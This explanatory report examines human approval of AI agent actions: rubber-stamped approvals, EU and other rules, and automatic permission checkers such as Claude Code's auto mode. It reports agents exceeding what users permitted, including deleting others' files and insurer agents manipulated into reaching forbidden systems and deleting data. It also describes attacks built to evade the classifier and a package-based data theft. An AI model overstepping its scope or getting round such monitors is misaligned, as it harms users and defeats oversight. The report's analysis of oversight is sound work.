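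At the end of March 2025, a federal judge in California allowed claims against Cigna for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition to go ahead because Cigna itself required a doctor to evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). The judge dismissed the claims for denied benefits but let the plaintiffs amend them. Thomson Reuters reports that the plaintiffs hadn't identified the specific terms of their health plans that entitled them to payment. The ruling didn't decide whether Cigna had broken the law.

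PXDX wasn't an AI agent and the doctors were approving refusals to pay, but the weakness in the approvals is the same. The record of a denial could be genuine, with a qualified doctor, a date and a particular claim, even if the doctor hadn't considered the patient's case. Information about time exposed the practice, and an approval record can easily leave that out.

### Making refusal a real possibility

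The obvious remedy is to send people fewer requests. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test supports this, but Yan's experiment suggests the benefit may be limited. One group in that experiment wrote standing rules in advance and received an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18. That group approved 66.8% of the out-of-bounds actions that reached them, compared with 40.3% for the group that decided on every action. The groups aren't fully comparable, because the rule-writers saw only the actions they had chosen to be asked about, and some had already banned whole categories. But the rule-writers' overall blocking rate was also about 20 percentage points lower.

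The rules failed mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the action came up. A standing approval saves attention only if it specifies which actions may go ahead and which may not.

Approvers also need time. If Adler approves forty invoices in four minutes, that is six seconds per invoice, which might be enough to notice a strange amount but hardly enough to look up an account number. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into the repair, so the difference doesn't prove that slower review finds more defects.

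A useful approval record would therefore include both when the request appeared on the approver's screen and when the approver answered. A one-second gap is strong evidence that nobody examined the request, though even an hour's gap is only weak evidence that somebody did. Yu and colleagues found that comments became fewer even as the median time from a change's submission to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because the work was waiting in a queue.

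The power to refuse is harder to measure, and these experiments didn't vary the burden of saying no. The case for it rests on incentives. At Cigna, agreeing with the algorithm took a click, while disagreeing would presumably have meant opening the patient's file. If Adler's manager complains about every late payment and never asks about the approved ones, Adler will learn to approve. A firm can make refusal easier by letting the approver send a request back with a question, and by accepting the delay. Salerno and colleagues recommend that software distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting the agent's whole approach, so that the agent doesn't respond to a rejection by proposing the same idea in another form.

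Planting test cases is the most direct way to measure whether people examine what they approve. A firm can use the method of Anthropic's experiment and occasionally show Adler an invoice with an altered account number. The firm would block the payment whatever Adler answers and mark the entry as a test so that it doesn't confuse an auditor. Yu and colleagues also suggest rotating reviewers and taking a second look when one person approves many actions in a row, which would help a firm decide where to test.

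Tests may also make people more attentive, but perhaps not for long. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 27.8% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second, after seeing the results of their earlier work. They caught 12 of 24 defects that came right after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that frequent tests are better than annual ones.

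An approver who catches all 20 planted invoices could still be missing as many as one in seven similar ones, and the test doesn't measure whether they would catch kinds of fraud that the firm didn't think to plant.

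## What do laws and official guidance require?

The EU's AI Act doesn't require anyone to approve the invoice. Its strictest rules cover uses such as recruitment and policing, and even those rules mostly require records and the ability for a person to step in. Payment law has separate rules on how a payer confirms a transfer.

A duty to keep records, a duty to make oversight possible and a duty to get a human decision before acting are separate, though easily confused. A firm could keep perfect logs and train excellent overseers without anyone approving any action beforehand.

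Two of the main sources are binding EU laws, the AI Act of 2024 and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has issued guidance specifically for agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the global financial system, has published voluntary practices for financial institutions. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) summarizes these practices.

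The AI Act divides its duties between providers, who develop an AI system and put it on the market or into use under their own name, and deployers, who use it in their work. A firm that builds an agent for its own staff can be both.

| Source | Status | Duty | Who has it | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Binding law | Keep records | Providers build in the logging; providers and deployers keep the logs | Applies from 2 December 2027 (Annex III uses) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I products) |
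| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Binding law | Enable oversight | Providers design for it; deployers assign the people | Same dates |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Binding law | Get two people's confirmation before acting on a remote biometric identification | Deployers, through measures the provider identifies | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Binding law | Get a human decision on matters that significantly affect someone, unless an exception applies | Whoever decides why and how to use the personal data | Has applied since 25 May 2018 |
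| Singapore's framework | Guidance | Require approval at important points, and audit the approvers | Organisations that deploy agents | Published January 2026 |
| FSB practices | Voluntary practices | Match oversight to risk, with triggers for approval | Financial institutions | Published 15 October 2026 |

### Which agents the AI Act covers

The AI Act's rules on logging and oversight apply only to "high-risk" systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose its provider intends it for, not on whether it is an agent.

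Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses in areas such as employment, education, essential services, law enforcement and border control. An AI system can also be high-risk if it is a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one. Paying suppliers is on neither list, so the invoice agent isn't high-risk. An agent that screens job applicants normally is, because Annex III covers recruitment. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people, and a tool that ranks applicants usually does.

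General-purpose agents complicate risk classification because a firm can use the same agent to process invoices and job applications. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a firm that changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. An office manager who sets a general assistant to rank applicants could therefore give the firm far more legal work than it expected.

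The European Commission's draft guidelines on classification, as summarized by the law firm Arthur Cox, count several AI systems that work together toward a high-risk purpose as one system, including agents that coordinate linked actions. A company couldn't avoid the rules by having one agent read applications, another score them and a third send the rejections. Adding a person to approve the result wouldn't avoid them either, because human involvement doesn't change what the system is for. The guidelines may change, but their reasoning on human involvement follows fairly directly from the EU AI Act, which already requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

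The Act also applies to providers established outside the EU if they put AI systems on the EU market, under Article 2, which is reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Annex III rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 and set a start date of 2 August 2028 for the rules on Annex I products. The amendment cites late technical standards and delays in setting up the national bodies that will assess compliance. It mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes for the types of system that an assessment body may examine, which puts no duty on firms that use agents.

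Under the amended Article 111, most systems already in use when the rules start are covered only if their design changes significantly after that date. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A provider may replace an agent's underlying model several times a year, and Article 111 doesn't say whether that counts as a significant change.

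### What the logs have to contain

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, detect substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act leaves most of the log's contents to the provider. For most high-risk systems it doesn't mention approvals, and it doesn't require hash chains, signatures or an independent record. An AI recruitment agent might meet the logging duty by recording "user clicked approve" itself, with no one verifying the entry.

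Keeping the logs is a separate duty. Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, and *Article 26*, on the European Commission's website, has a matching rule for deployers. Both require the period to suit the system's purpose, and other laws may lengthen or shorten the six-month minimum. That minimum is rather short for agents. Anthropic found one of its security incidents in records it had kept for about seven months, and a firm that deleted its logs after six months would no longer have had those records.

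The duty to keep logs is also limited to those "under their control". If a recruitment agent runs on its provider's computers, the employer may not hold any logs. It may then have little duty to keep them, but it would also struggle to answer a rejected applicant who asks what happened. The employer could address this with a contract that requires the provider to hand over logs on request.

IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, written for the original 2026 deadline, says that most medium-sized companies have a policy on how long to keep records, but often can't prove that it covers their particular AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. Banks and other financial institutions must keep the logs with the documents that financial law already requires, which may make this easier for them.

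### Oversight without approval

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to this task must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
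- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse what it produced;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

The list describes abilities and does not require a person to approve each action before the system takes it. The power to "reverse" an output implies that some outputs will take effect first. If an agent moves applicants between stages of a hiring process, it might well be enough for a recruiter to watch the results and be able to put an applicant back and stop the agent.

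Article 14 arguably requires more in some cases. It aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the oversight must fit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. PocketOS's agent deleted a live database in nine seconds. If a high-risk system could do irreversible harm that fast, its overseer couldn't use a stop button in time, and the provider would struggle to call the oversight effective. The provider would then need prior approval, a delay or a hard limit on what the system could do. But the Act doesn't specify which, so Article 14 still isn't a general duty to get approval.

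Article 14 is one of the few laws to name automation bias, but on this point it requires only that overseers be able to "remain aware" of the tendency. Awareness alone may not help much, since few people in the experiment by Li and colleagues noticed anything unusual after the general warning. A provider could claim to have met this requirement by putting a paragraph about automation bias in the manual, but would find it harder to argue that the system as a whole allowed effective oversight.

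Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The deployer must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

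Authority is probably the hardest of these to show. According to IAPP, companies tend to produce an organisational chart as proof of oversight. Better evidence would name the reviewer and specify what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention, and where problems are escalated. It would also include a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. Almost all of this can exist before the system takes its first action, so an inspector could reasonably ask for it on the first day.

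### Two people for a biometric match

The AI Act requires human confirmation before action in one narrow case, remote biometric identification. These systems recognise people at a distance, for example by matching faces in a crowd against a database. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act or make a decision based on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

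Suppose a stadium legally used such a system, and it matched a visitor to a list of banned fans. Two trained people would each have to compare the images and confirm the match before staff could turn the visitor away. A colleague couldn't just sign off on the first person's confirmation, because the two verifications must be separate. The requirement doesn't cover biometric checks that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as unlocking a phone with a fingerprint.

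The two-person rule has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which covers many of the most likely users. The exception applies only where another EU or national law treats the rule as disproportionate. A police force might therefore need only one person to confirm a match that leads to an arrest, while a private company needs two to refuse someone entry.

Article 12(3) is much more specific than the general logging rule. For these systems, the log must record at least when each use began and ended, which reference database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and the identities of the two people who verified the result, so an auditor knows whom to question.

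But it doesn't expressly require the log to record when each person confirmed the match or what each of them concluded. A log with only the minimum contents could show that two named people were involved, but not that both had confirmed the match before the staff acted. A deployer that wants to prove compliance with Article 14(5) should also keep the confirmation times in an independent record.

The Act also requires outside permission for some police uses. Under Article 26(10), a police force that searches recorded footage for a particular suspect or convicted person must request authorization from a court or an administrative authority. It may ask beforehand, or without undue delay and within 48 hours. If the request is refused, the police must stop at once and delete the personal data linked to that use. Police need no authorization for the initial identification of a potential suspect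 from objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the offence.

This resembles the hospital's break-glass access, but with a deadline and an outside reviewer. Authorization after a search is a weaker protection than authorization before it, because deleting the data can't erase what an officer has already learned from a match. The authorization also permits only one search and doesn't confirm any match that search produces. The Act separately bars the police from using the output of these searches as the sole basis for a decision that has adverse legal effects on a person.

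Article 5 generally requires police to get authorization before each use of live biometric identification in public places. In urgent cases, they may start without it but must request it within 24 hours. Article 5 has applied since 2 February 2025, so the postponement doesn't affect it.

### When a person's decision doesn't count

Article 22 of the GDPR, which predates the AI Act and already applies, comes closer than the Act to requiring human approval in ordinary business. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human intervention. The right applies whether the software is an agent, another kind of AI or a simple formula.

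A company may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. An employer with a recruitment agent can therefore either have someone genuinely decide on each applicant, or rely on an exception that fits and offer human review afterward. Extra limits apply to sensitive data such as health records.

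An obvious way to get around the word "solely" is to have someone click "confirm" at the end. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a related problem in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023 (case C-634/21).

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells scores estimating how likely people are to repay. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the banks made the decisions.

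The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was concerned about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. The applicant then couldn't use Article 22 against SCHUFA, and the bank probably couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated. The Court of Justice also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so people are protected without having to object first.

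An AI agent may therefore be making the decision even when a person gives the final approval. Suppose a recruitment agent recommends rejecting 250 applicants, and a manager confirms all the rejections in ten minutes, or 2.4 seconds each. The manager formally approved every rejection, but in practice the agent's recommendations determined the outcome.

SCHUFA does not clearly settle this example, because the case concerned a score that one company passed to another, and the court set no rate of agreement above which human involvement stops counting. European data protection authorities covered approval within a single organisation more directly in guidelines from 2018. Under those guidelines, a company can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The review must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence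 to change the decision. A European insurer that denied claims in batches, as Cigna reportedly did, would have great trouble meeting that standard.

Regulators have since looked more closely at what makes human involvement meaningful. The Dutch data protection authority consulted on draft guidance in March 2025 and noted that time pressure and unclear screens can affect a reviewer's decision. In September 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, published a briefing in which it called many common assumptions about human oversight too optimistic. Neither document creates new law, but according to both, whether involvement is meaningful depends partly on the reviewer's working conditions.

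Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision came from profiling. The Act allows more decisions to be fully automated than EU law does, subject to safeguards.

If a person genuinely decides each case, a company's hiring decisions can fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR. But the recruitment agent remains high-risk under the AI Act, at least on the Commission's draft interpretation. From December 2027 the employer may therefore need logs and trained overseers even if a manager reads every application.

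Under the GDPR, a company must also be able to demonstrate that it complies. For a human decision, a record of what the reviewer saw, how long they had and how often they disagreed with the AI would help. Article 22 protects people from decisions about them, so it does not cover many other sensitive actions, such as deleting a database or paying an ordinary supplier's invoice.

### Singapore's guidance for agents

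Singapore's framework is about those actions. It first appeared in January 2026. Version 1.5 followed on 20 May, after more than 60 companies had commented, and was updated on 5 June. The framework is guidance, so ignoring it is not in itself illegal.

IMDA recommends that organisations define points where a person must approve an agent's next action. These actions include high-stakes ones, such as editing sensitive data or making a final medical or legal decision, and irreversible ones, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments. Unusual behaviour should also trigger a request for approval, such as when a delivery agent picks a route twice as long as the median. Users may also set their own limits, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount.

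The framework doesn't require approval for every email and every payment, though a strict reading would suggest it does. It states that constant human oversight becomes impractical at scale, and describes several degrees of involvement, from a person who approves every action to one who only observes while the agent works, perhaps with an audit afterward. In one of the middle arrangements, the agent needs approval only at critical steps, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount. The organisation must choose the degree of involvement and judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

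The advice on approval requests is more detailed than anything in the AI Act. Requests should be short and clear, without long logs or raw data, but should state the risk. Reviewers may do better to edit a plan than to accept or reject it. For high-risk actions, the organisation can require reviewers to write a reason before they approve or refuse. That would slow down a manager who wanted to confirm 250 rejections in ten minutes, although the manager could still paste in the same reason each time.

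IMDA also recommends regular audits of the approvers. An organisation can track how often approvers reject or change an agent's actions, how quickly they respond, and whose decisions differ sharply from the rest. A low rejection rate or very short response times may indicate rubber-stamping. These figures are easy to collect, but they are only warnings, and planted test cases are a better measure.

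The framework suggests denying an action by default if the approver can't be reached or if the agent tries something new that no approval policy covers. Firms can't assume their software does this, since the service Shaw tested allowed the action by default.

The case study on Tencent shows how hard it is to apply all this without tiring people out. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, can read files without approval. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, but permission to run a shell command can be permanent for a project or command. This seems backwards, since shell commands are riskier than file edits. Tencent addresses this with a monitor that looks for suspicious commands and asks for approval again, even if the user has already allowed the pattern. Safety therefore depends heavily on how well the monitor works, but the case study gives no figures on its performance.

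CodeBuddy also explains complicated commands in plain language. In Tencent's example, a database backup comes with an explanation that the operation only reads data. This helps users who can't read the command. But the example is in the first person, which suggests that the agent writes the explanation, so users should be able to see the exact command next to it.

The framework's rule of thumb is that a person shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves, and that the organisation should clearly record each delegation. For example, if Adler can approve payments up to $50,000, Adler's standing approval shouldn't let the agent pay $60,000.

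### The Financial Stability Board's practices

Banks and insurers already work under stricter rules than most companies, including securities rules that require automatic controls on trading. The FSB's report of 15 October 2026, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence*, sets out 12 further practices, four on governing AI across the organisation and eight on managing it from selection to use. The tenth calls for human supervision proportionate to the risk, complexity and autonomy of each application. The third covers risk management, including documentation and records of AI use.

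The board says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an AI agent must seek human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters story. This is close to Singapore's approach, which also leaves each institution to decide where the triggers should be.

The FSB's sound practices for adopting AI are not binding, and DIGIT reports that institutions can adapt them to their size, complexity and exposure to risk. Slides presented at an outreach event in July, titled FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), described them as a reference mainly for boards and senior managers, not an international standard. National supervisors could still ask a bank how its arrangements compare, so its board would be unwise to ignore them.

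The June 2026 consultation draft had already acknowledged that people can review little at scale. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* interprets the draft as steering banks toward software that monitors other software. The final version added material on agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers.

One of the report's case studies suggests that rules telling an agent to ask for approval have a limit. A large life insurer found in testing that its agents could be manipulated into trying to reach systems they weren't permitted to use, and one tried to delete data files. A manipulated agent might never ask, so the insurer would need to put the trigger for approval in a system that the agent can't change.

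## Can an automatic rule count as approval?

A trigger that the agent can't change is an automatic rule, because software selects which actions need a person's approval. Such a rule can block dangerous actions, and there is fair evidence that it often does so more reliably than people who click through requests all day. But when an approval rule lets a payment through, nobody has decided on that payment. At most, the rule applies a decision someone made earlier about payments of that kind.

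### Lists, past approvals and models that judge

The simplest approval rule is a fixed list or limit. If the invoice agent may pay listed suppliers up to $50,000, software compares each payment with the list and the limit. The same request always gets the same answer, and anyone can see why a payment passed. But the rule tests only what its author thought to write down. If it checks only the supplier's name and the amount, a payment within the limit will pass even if the supplier's bank account has been changed. Rules for shell commands have the same weakness. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, a guide for users of its coding agent, warns that even a narrow rule can let through a destructive argument that the rule's author didn't anticipate.

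Software can also learn a rule from past approvals. *Hedwig* (2026), a design for coding agents, trains a small statistical classifier on a user's earlier decisions. In its evaluation, the software inferred that one simulated user, who approved 95% of requests, wanted fewer interruptions. It stopped asking for approval of low-risk plans but still asked when there were warning signs such as security-sensitive files.

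A learned rule can't distinguish a considered approval from a reflexive one. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, so a rule trained on their clicks might mainly learn their habit of approving. Similar cases can also require different decisions. Bindschaedler and colleagues ran into this problem when they reused past decisions.

The third kind of rule is an AI model that judges each action against the user's request and a written policy. It can handle actions that nobody listed, but its mistakes are harder to predict than those of a list. Claude Code's auto mode uses such a model, along with fixed rules.

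### How auto mode decides

Anthropic described the design in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). Each action goes through the same steps:

1. Claude Code checks the user's own rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. It sets aside rules so broad that they would permit almost any command.
2. It allows actions that only read data, and edits to files in the working folder, with exceptions for sensitive files such as its own settings.
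3. It sends everything else to the classifier, including most shell commands and network requests.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, Claude receives a notice and looks for another way to do the task.

The classifier receives the user's messages, most of the agent's tool calls and the project's written instructions. It doesn't receive Claude's explanations, so Claude can't use them to influence its decision. It also doesn't receive the contents of files and webpages that Claude reads, which might contain instructions hidden by an attacker. As a result, Anthropic acknowledges, if the user never mentioned "job abc123", the classifier can't determine whether Claude found that identifier in a search or invented it.

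The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that errs toward blocking, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, compared with 0.4% for the two stages together.

By default, the classifier blocks actions such as running code straight from the internet, changing production systems, deleting cloud storage in bulk and destroying files that existed before the session. A user can lift most of these blocks by asking for the exact action. For example, "force-push this branch" authorizes a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but "clean up the repo" doesn't. A few blocks remain even when the user asks for the exact action. To send company secrets to an outside service, for example, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command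 personally.

After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and asks the user, then resumes if the user approves the action. In an unattended run, nobody is there to ask, so the blocked action doesn't run and Claude carries on with the rest of the task. A user who always wants to decide on a certain action can write a rule that forces a prompt. Typing "don't push until I review" in the chat is less dependable, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, because Claude Code shortens long conversations and may drop that message.

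Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several paid plans on August 14, 2026. According to Anthropic's documentation, by early December current versions of Claude Code started interactive sessions in auto mode in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code, and not only on those plans. Users and organisations can still choose another mode. Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations.

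### When nobody has stated the limits

The classifier's hardest task is determining what the user has permitted. In March, Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had approved it. For example, one user had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push.

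Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this problem on three products in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They gave each agent 128 tasks, such as deleting old test files. Each task had an answer key listing the items the agent was allowed to touch, but the requests often left these limits out. One request was to delete old files, without saying whose, and the agent proposed deleting a colleague's.

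The automatic checkers approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. The researchers then replayed the recorded actions, first with the original requests and then with a sentence stating which owner, environment and component the user meant.

| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | With limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | With limits stated |
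|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

A stronger model made no improvement in Codex or Qwen Code. In Claude Code, it appeared to cut wrong approvals from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the model refused to answer and the software treats a refusal as a block.

These figures are much worse than the 89% of dangerous commands that auto mode caught in Anthropic's own test, probably because the tests measure different things. Anthropic's commands were clearly dangerous, whereas deleting old files is ordinary work and is wrong only if the files belong to someone else. In 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, neither the request nor anything the agent had read mentioned the relevant limit, so a person with the same information might have done no better.

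Stating the limits also changed what the agents tried to do. In 384 new runs with the limits included, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action. But these limits were complete because Yang and colleagues took them from the answer key, and a real user will forget some.

Codex sometimes treated an action as permitted because it was probably harmless. It rates both how well the user has authorized an action and how risky the action is. In one replay with the limits stated, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorized and of medium risk but still approved 16 of them, mostly with a comment that the action was small or reversible.

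### The argument that a rule isn't approval

The argument against counting a rule's "yes" as approval has four premises:

1. The requirement asks for an identified person's decision on this action.
2. The author of the rule decided on a class of actions, and may not have foreseen this one.
3. Nobody can say why the rule allowed this action.
4. The party being checked may run the checker.

The first two premises are enough for the main conclusion. Suppose a firm's policy requires two people to approve each wire transfer over $100,000. If an automatic rule allows these transfers instead, the firm hasn't followed its policy, even if every transfer was correct. The last two premises also cast doubt on whether the rule is good evidence of anybody's decision.

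The first premise is true of fewer requirements than people tend to assume. Most laws and guidance on agents call for records, or for people who can step in, and let firms choose where a person must decide.

The rules that people write for themselves show why the second premise is the strongest. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt, according to Anthropic. The figure for users who allowed every shell command was 5%, and 43% had rules for programs such as Python that have the same effect. Someone who allows any command that starts with "python" may be thinking of a test script, but a Python program can delete a database or upload a customer list.

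Anthropic's wording doesn't make clear whether those percentages refer to all active users or only to those who had written rules. If they refer to all active users, almost everyone who had written a shell rule had in effect allowed arbitrary code. Otherwise, about half had. Either way, many users had "approved" actions they had never imagined. Auto mode suspends these broad rules, but they apply again when the user leaves it.

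A user may play an even smaller part in writing the rules. Claude Code offers to draft a user's auto mode settings from the project's files and the commands Claude ran in recent sessions. The user accepts or discards the draft as a whole and can edit it later. Someone who accepts it has made a decision but may not have considered each line.

Whether the third premise holds depends on the kind of rule. An approval under a fixed limit can be explained completely by saying that the payment was under $50,000 and the supplier was on the list. A model may decide without giving any explanation. Most actions pass auto mode's quick first stage, which involves no written reasoning, and in most sessions even a blocked action comes only with the words "Blocked by classifier". A model's decisions can also vary for the same actions. When Yang and colleagues ran the same 24 out-of-scope actions through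 Claude Code's usual checker three times, it approved 13, 10 and 16 of them.

Neither an automatic rule's decision nor a person's click comes with a reason. But an auditor can ask the person why they approved a payment, and their employer can hold them to the answer.

The fourth premise is often true today. Anthropic makes both Claude and the classifier that checks it. In the version of Qwen Code that Yang and colleagues tested, the same model proposed the actions and judged them. When an organisation uses auto mode, a developer can add an exception that overrides one of its ordinary block rules. The organisation can prevent this by putting a flat prohibition in its centrally managed settings, because Claude Code applies that prohibition before the classifier sees the action. The premise is therefore an objection to a common arrangement, which an organisation can change without giving up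 automatic rules.

### What automatic checks prevent

People who favour automatic checks can accept all of this and reply that firms ask for approval mainly to prevent harm. If a person would approve a command that deletes a database and the software would block it, relying on the person gives the firm someone to hold responsible but loses the database. This worry is more than theoretical, because the professional testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

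Anthropic has also compared the two methods in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and had an AI model grade how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Severe harm meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database. The agent did severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic reports that auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity it tested.

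The comparison is seriously limited because it uses flagged sessions, not a random sample. If each method had 10,000 sessions and the safety systems flagged 100 with manual approval and 300 in auto mode, Anthropic's rates would mean about six harmful sessions with manual approval and seven in auto mode. Auto mode would then have a lower percentage of harmful sessions among those flagged, but slightly more harmful sessions in total. Anthropic doesn't give the numbers needed to rule this out. The sessions also came only from users who had agreed to share their data.

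Users also choose their mode, and may choose manual approval for work where mistakes do the most damage. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts on Anthropic's blog, quotes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who uses auto mode for most tasks but checks each tool call by hand when working on production systems. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. If many users keep manual approval for riskier work, manual sessions would contain more severe harm even if people were better reviewers than auto mode.

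Other evidence suggests that the checks prevent real damage. Inside Anthropic, auto mode stopped Claude from killing processes across about 2,000 computing units and, after an upload failed, from publishing an internal report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier missed 12% of the artificial attacks that Apollo Research, a safety company, built to get past it, and 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about its surroundings.

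In a second outside test, by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude with hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode. But the newest Claude models resisted all but 0.09% of attacks even without the checks, so the test shows little about how much the classifier adds. Willison describes an attack that he doubts any version of auto mode could stop. A software package's instructions tell the agent to fetch some files with a second package, which steals the user's data. The command looks like a normal part of running the tests.

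Automatic checks probably prevent more harm than routine approval prompts, which is the comparison that matters for most coding work. It is still unclear whether they prevent more harm than a careful specialist who gets a few important requests.

### The SEC's rule for stockbrokers

Financial regulators accepted automatic checks long before AI agents existed, because trading had become too fast for people to check each order. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). The rule covers brokers who can send orders directly to an exchange.

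To show why the checks must come first, the SEC gave the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. In two minutes, it would place 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Only software can check orders at that speed. Under the rule, a broker's controls must be reasonably designed to stop orders before they reach the market if they exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes.

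The rule also specifies who must run the checker. Some brokers had let customers trade under the broker's identity and relied on the customers' assurances that they had suitable controls. The SEC ended this by requiring the controls to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions for other registered brokers.

The broker must keep a written description of its controls and review how well they work at least once a year. According to the SEC's guide to the rule, the chief executive must then certify each year that the controls comply and that the review took place. This makes a named person answerable for the checks that every order goes through, although the certificate doesn't approve any particular order.

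Knight Capital, a large US broker, showed what can happen without adequate controls. In late July 2012, it incorrectly installed new code in the system that sent its orders to the market, which activated an old, defective function that couldn't recognise when an order had been filled. On August 1, while processing 212 customer orders, the system sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million, according to the SEC (2013).

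Before the market opened, another of Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the faulty system and identified an error. Nobody acted on them that day. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, so staff may have had little reason to treat them as urgent. Still, the emails show that a record achieves little if nothing stops the action.

A fairly simple rule could have limited the damage by comparing the orders that left Knight's system with the orders that had come in, because the gap between 212 and 4 million was so large. Knight had no adequate control of this kind, and its financial limits couldn't stop orders that took the whole firm past its capital threshold.

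The market access rule was already in force, so the requirement alone wasn't enough. In its reviews, Knight had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the order system failed. Its chief executive's certificate for 2012 also left out the required statement that the controls complied with the rule. Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

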